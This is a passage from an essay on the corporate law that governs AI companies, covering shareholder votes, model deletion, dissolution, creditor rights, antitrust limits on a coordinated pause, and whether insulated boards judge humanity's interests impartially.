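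A board that wants to help a rival may need its shareholders' approval. Under section 271 of Delaware's corporation law, a company that sells, leases or exchanges all or substantially all of its assets needs approval from the holders of a majority of its outstanding voting stock. An exclusive transfer of an AI company's best model could well qualify, because courts consider whether the assets are vital to the business as well as their share of the total. Giving the rival a copy probably would not, since the company would keep the original. A gift is also not literally a sale, lease or exchange, though a judge might be reluctant to let directors avoid a vote by giving the assets away.

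At OpenAI, the Foundation has to approve any sale of "material assets", which includes many deals too small to require a stockholder vote under section 271.

Computing contracts may be a bigger obstacle than the law of directors' duties. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has roughly $800 billion in computing commitments and had $131 billion on hand at the time of its October filing. Even if the company received all of the $81.3 billion from the November share offering, the two sums together would cover little more than a quarter of those commitments. The payments fall due over many years, and rivals short of computing power might take over some of the contracts. But a company that stopped building new models would still owe the money and would have less revenue to pay it with.

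### Deleting the weights and dissolving the company

An ordinary board could lawfully delete a model that threatened the company itself. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, including $20 billion for one dangerous model, and would go bankrupt if thieves stole that model and caused a disaster. Deleting the model would leave shareholders with a certain $80 billion, so keeping it is worth more on average only if the chance of such a theft is below 20%. Deletion is prudent if the chance is higher, but an ordinary board that deletes the model for humanity's sake when the chance is lower is destroying shareholders' property, and a judge might well call it waste.

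A standard PBC's directors can count the people whom the disaster would hurt, so they could justify deletion even if the risk of disaster were much lower. They would still have to show that a sensible person might approve the decision. A judge would want to know why they had not instead encrypted the weights and locked them away, which would prevent much of the harm and could be reversed. The directors would need a good answer, such as evidence that a foreign intelligence service was already inside the company's network. Deletion would be very hard to defend if customers already had copies, or if a rival was about to release an equally dangerous model.

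OpenAI's directors would not have to weigh the shareholders' loss, but they would have to believe that deleting the model served humanity, even after accounting for any medical research it might have sped up.

As worded, section 271 does not require a shareholder vote to delete the AI, because deletion is not a sale, lease or exchange. A shareholder who learned of the plan in time could ask a judge to block it. After the deletion, shareholders could seek only damages, and directors protected by a safe harbour or an exculpation clause would owe none.

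Under section 275, by contrast, the board normally proposes a dissolution and the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it. Directors' duties to the public do not bind shareholders, who may generally vote in their own financial interest. OpenAI's Foundation owns 26% of the PBC, so if votes follow ownership it would need support from Microsoft or from many employees and other investors. At Anthropic, the founders could win a shareholder vote unless the charter requires a larger majority, but four of the seven directors would first have to propose the dissolution.

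A company that dissolves must first pay its creditors or set money aside for them. Suppose a company has cash, chips and buildings worth $60 billion, model weights worth $100 billion and debts of $50 billion. If it deletes the weights and closes, its lenders are repaid in full and its shareholders get the remaining $10 billion. If its debts are $90 billion, the lenders lose $30 billion, and the board has given up money that was owed to them.

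Those lenders have several legal protections. Their loan agreements may forbid the company to destroy or give away its main assets. If a company makes a gift when it cannot pay its debts, or becomes unable to pay them as a result, creditors can usually recover the gift from the recipient. In *Gheewalla* (2007), the Delaware Supreme Court held that creditors can bring derivative suits against a company's directors if the company is insolvent, but not if it is merely close to insolvency. MPower's experience shows that a public mission counts for little with lenders. Its board handed over control of the company because its loan terms required cash that it did not have.

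### Can companies slow down together?

Much of the case against these sacrifices is that a rival would carry on. During 2026, people at the leading AI companies began to call for joint restraint. In June, Anthropic suggested that a slowdown might benefit the world if its peers around the world agreed and somebody could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the obstacle as a prisoner's dilemma.

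The duties of an ordinary board can create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all paused. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and the race between companies carries a 6% chance of a disaster that would destroy it, so carrying on has an expected value of $94 billion. Pausing alone costs $20 billion in lost business and lowers the risk only to 5%, leaving an expected value of $76 billion. If every company pauses, each loses only $3 billion and the risk falls to 1%, for an expected value of about $96 billion. A joint pause would then benefit shareholders, so even Meta's board could vote for it.

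Antitrust law is an obstacle to any agreement between AI companies to pause. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and agreements between competitors to produce less are a classic target. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that the law might prevent the coordinated pause Anthropic raised. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its engineers had to avoid competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. Courts let competitors write safety standards together in some circumstances, so a narrow agreement on testing would be much legally safer than an agreement to stop. The OpenAI Charter's promise to "stop competing" with another company could raise the same problem if the two companies signed a contract to do so.

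Public benefit status does not free directors from the duty to obey the law. Congress could remove the legal doubt by passing an exemption.

The proposals of late 2026 partly avoid the problem. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

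Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's record on the measure Pachocki had suggested, which is how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. He offered to work on shared measures but saw drawbacks in this one. For example, it does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

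As Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, companies would adopt common limits "individually". That matters legally because a company that sets its own limit has not agreed to anything with a competitor. But prosecutors can infer an agreement from behaviour, and a public invitation followed by matching announcements is the sort of evidence they look for. The companies would lower their legal risk if each board recorded its own reasons and kept its limit whether or not the others kept theirs.

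The directors' duties would allow either company to act alone. Anthropic's board may stop training larger models tomorrow if it has weighed the cost to shareholders. If Mowshowitz reads its filing correctly, the company has ruled out stopping alone, but that is a business choice, and the balancing requirement does not compel it. OpenAI's directors have even less excuse, because on a safety issue they may not cite the shareholders' loss as a reason to wait for others. They could still lawfully argue that stopping alone would give the lead to someone more reckless and leave humanity worse off.

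Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI, acting alone, paused some training and testing when its Astra model approached a critical level of hacking ability, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. No shareholder appears to have sued over it. A pause of weeks is weak evidence about what would happen in a pause of years, but it shows that a company can act before its rivals agree to.

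### Permission and impartiality

A board that may put humanity first is still not an impartial judge of humanity's interests. An impartial judge would count a dollar's worth of harm the same whoever suffered it, and so would delay the model in the water-supply example. A standard PBC's board may lawfully release that model.

The directors may also have money at stake. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and one director owns $4 billion of its shares. A delay that costs shareholders $2 billion costs that director $8 million. If the delay prevents $5 billion of harm spread evenly over 8 billion people, the director's own share of the benefit is about 63 cents. Section 365(c) nevertheless allows the director to vote with the safe harbour's full protection, and the people who would bear most of the harm cannot sue the board or vote it out.

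Fried and Reiter call directors who owe investors nothing "agents without principals", and argue that freedom from investors does not make people impartial. Such directors still have careers, friends and political convictions. OpenAI's board owed investors nothing in November 2023, and it misjudged its own employees within days. Fried and Reiter add that one or two such boards would do little good, since other companies would rush to take up any profitable work they abandoned.

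The reply is a good reason not to trust a board merely because it has no investors to please, but a much weaker reason to give investors the deciding vote, because their interests are known to differ from the public's in the cases that matter here. Fried and Reiter do not claim otherwise, and write that they do not know whether society is better off with OpenAI's insulated directors, who might do too little, too much or, with luck, the right amount.
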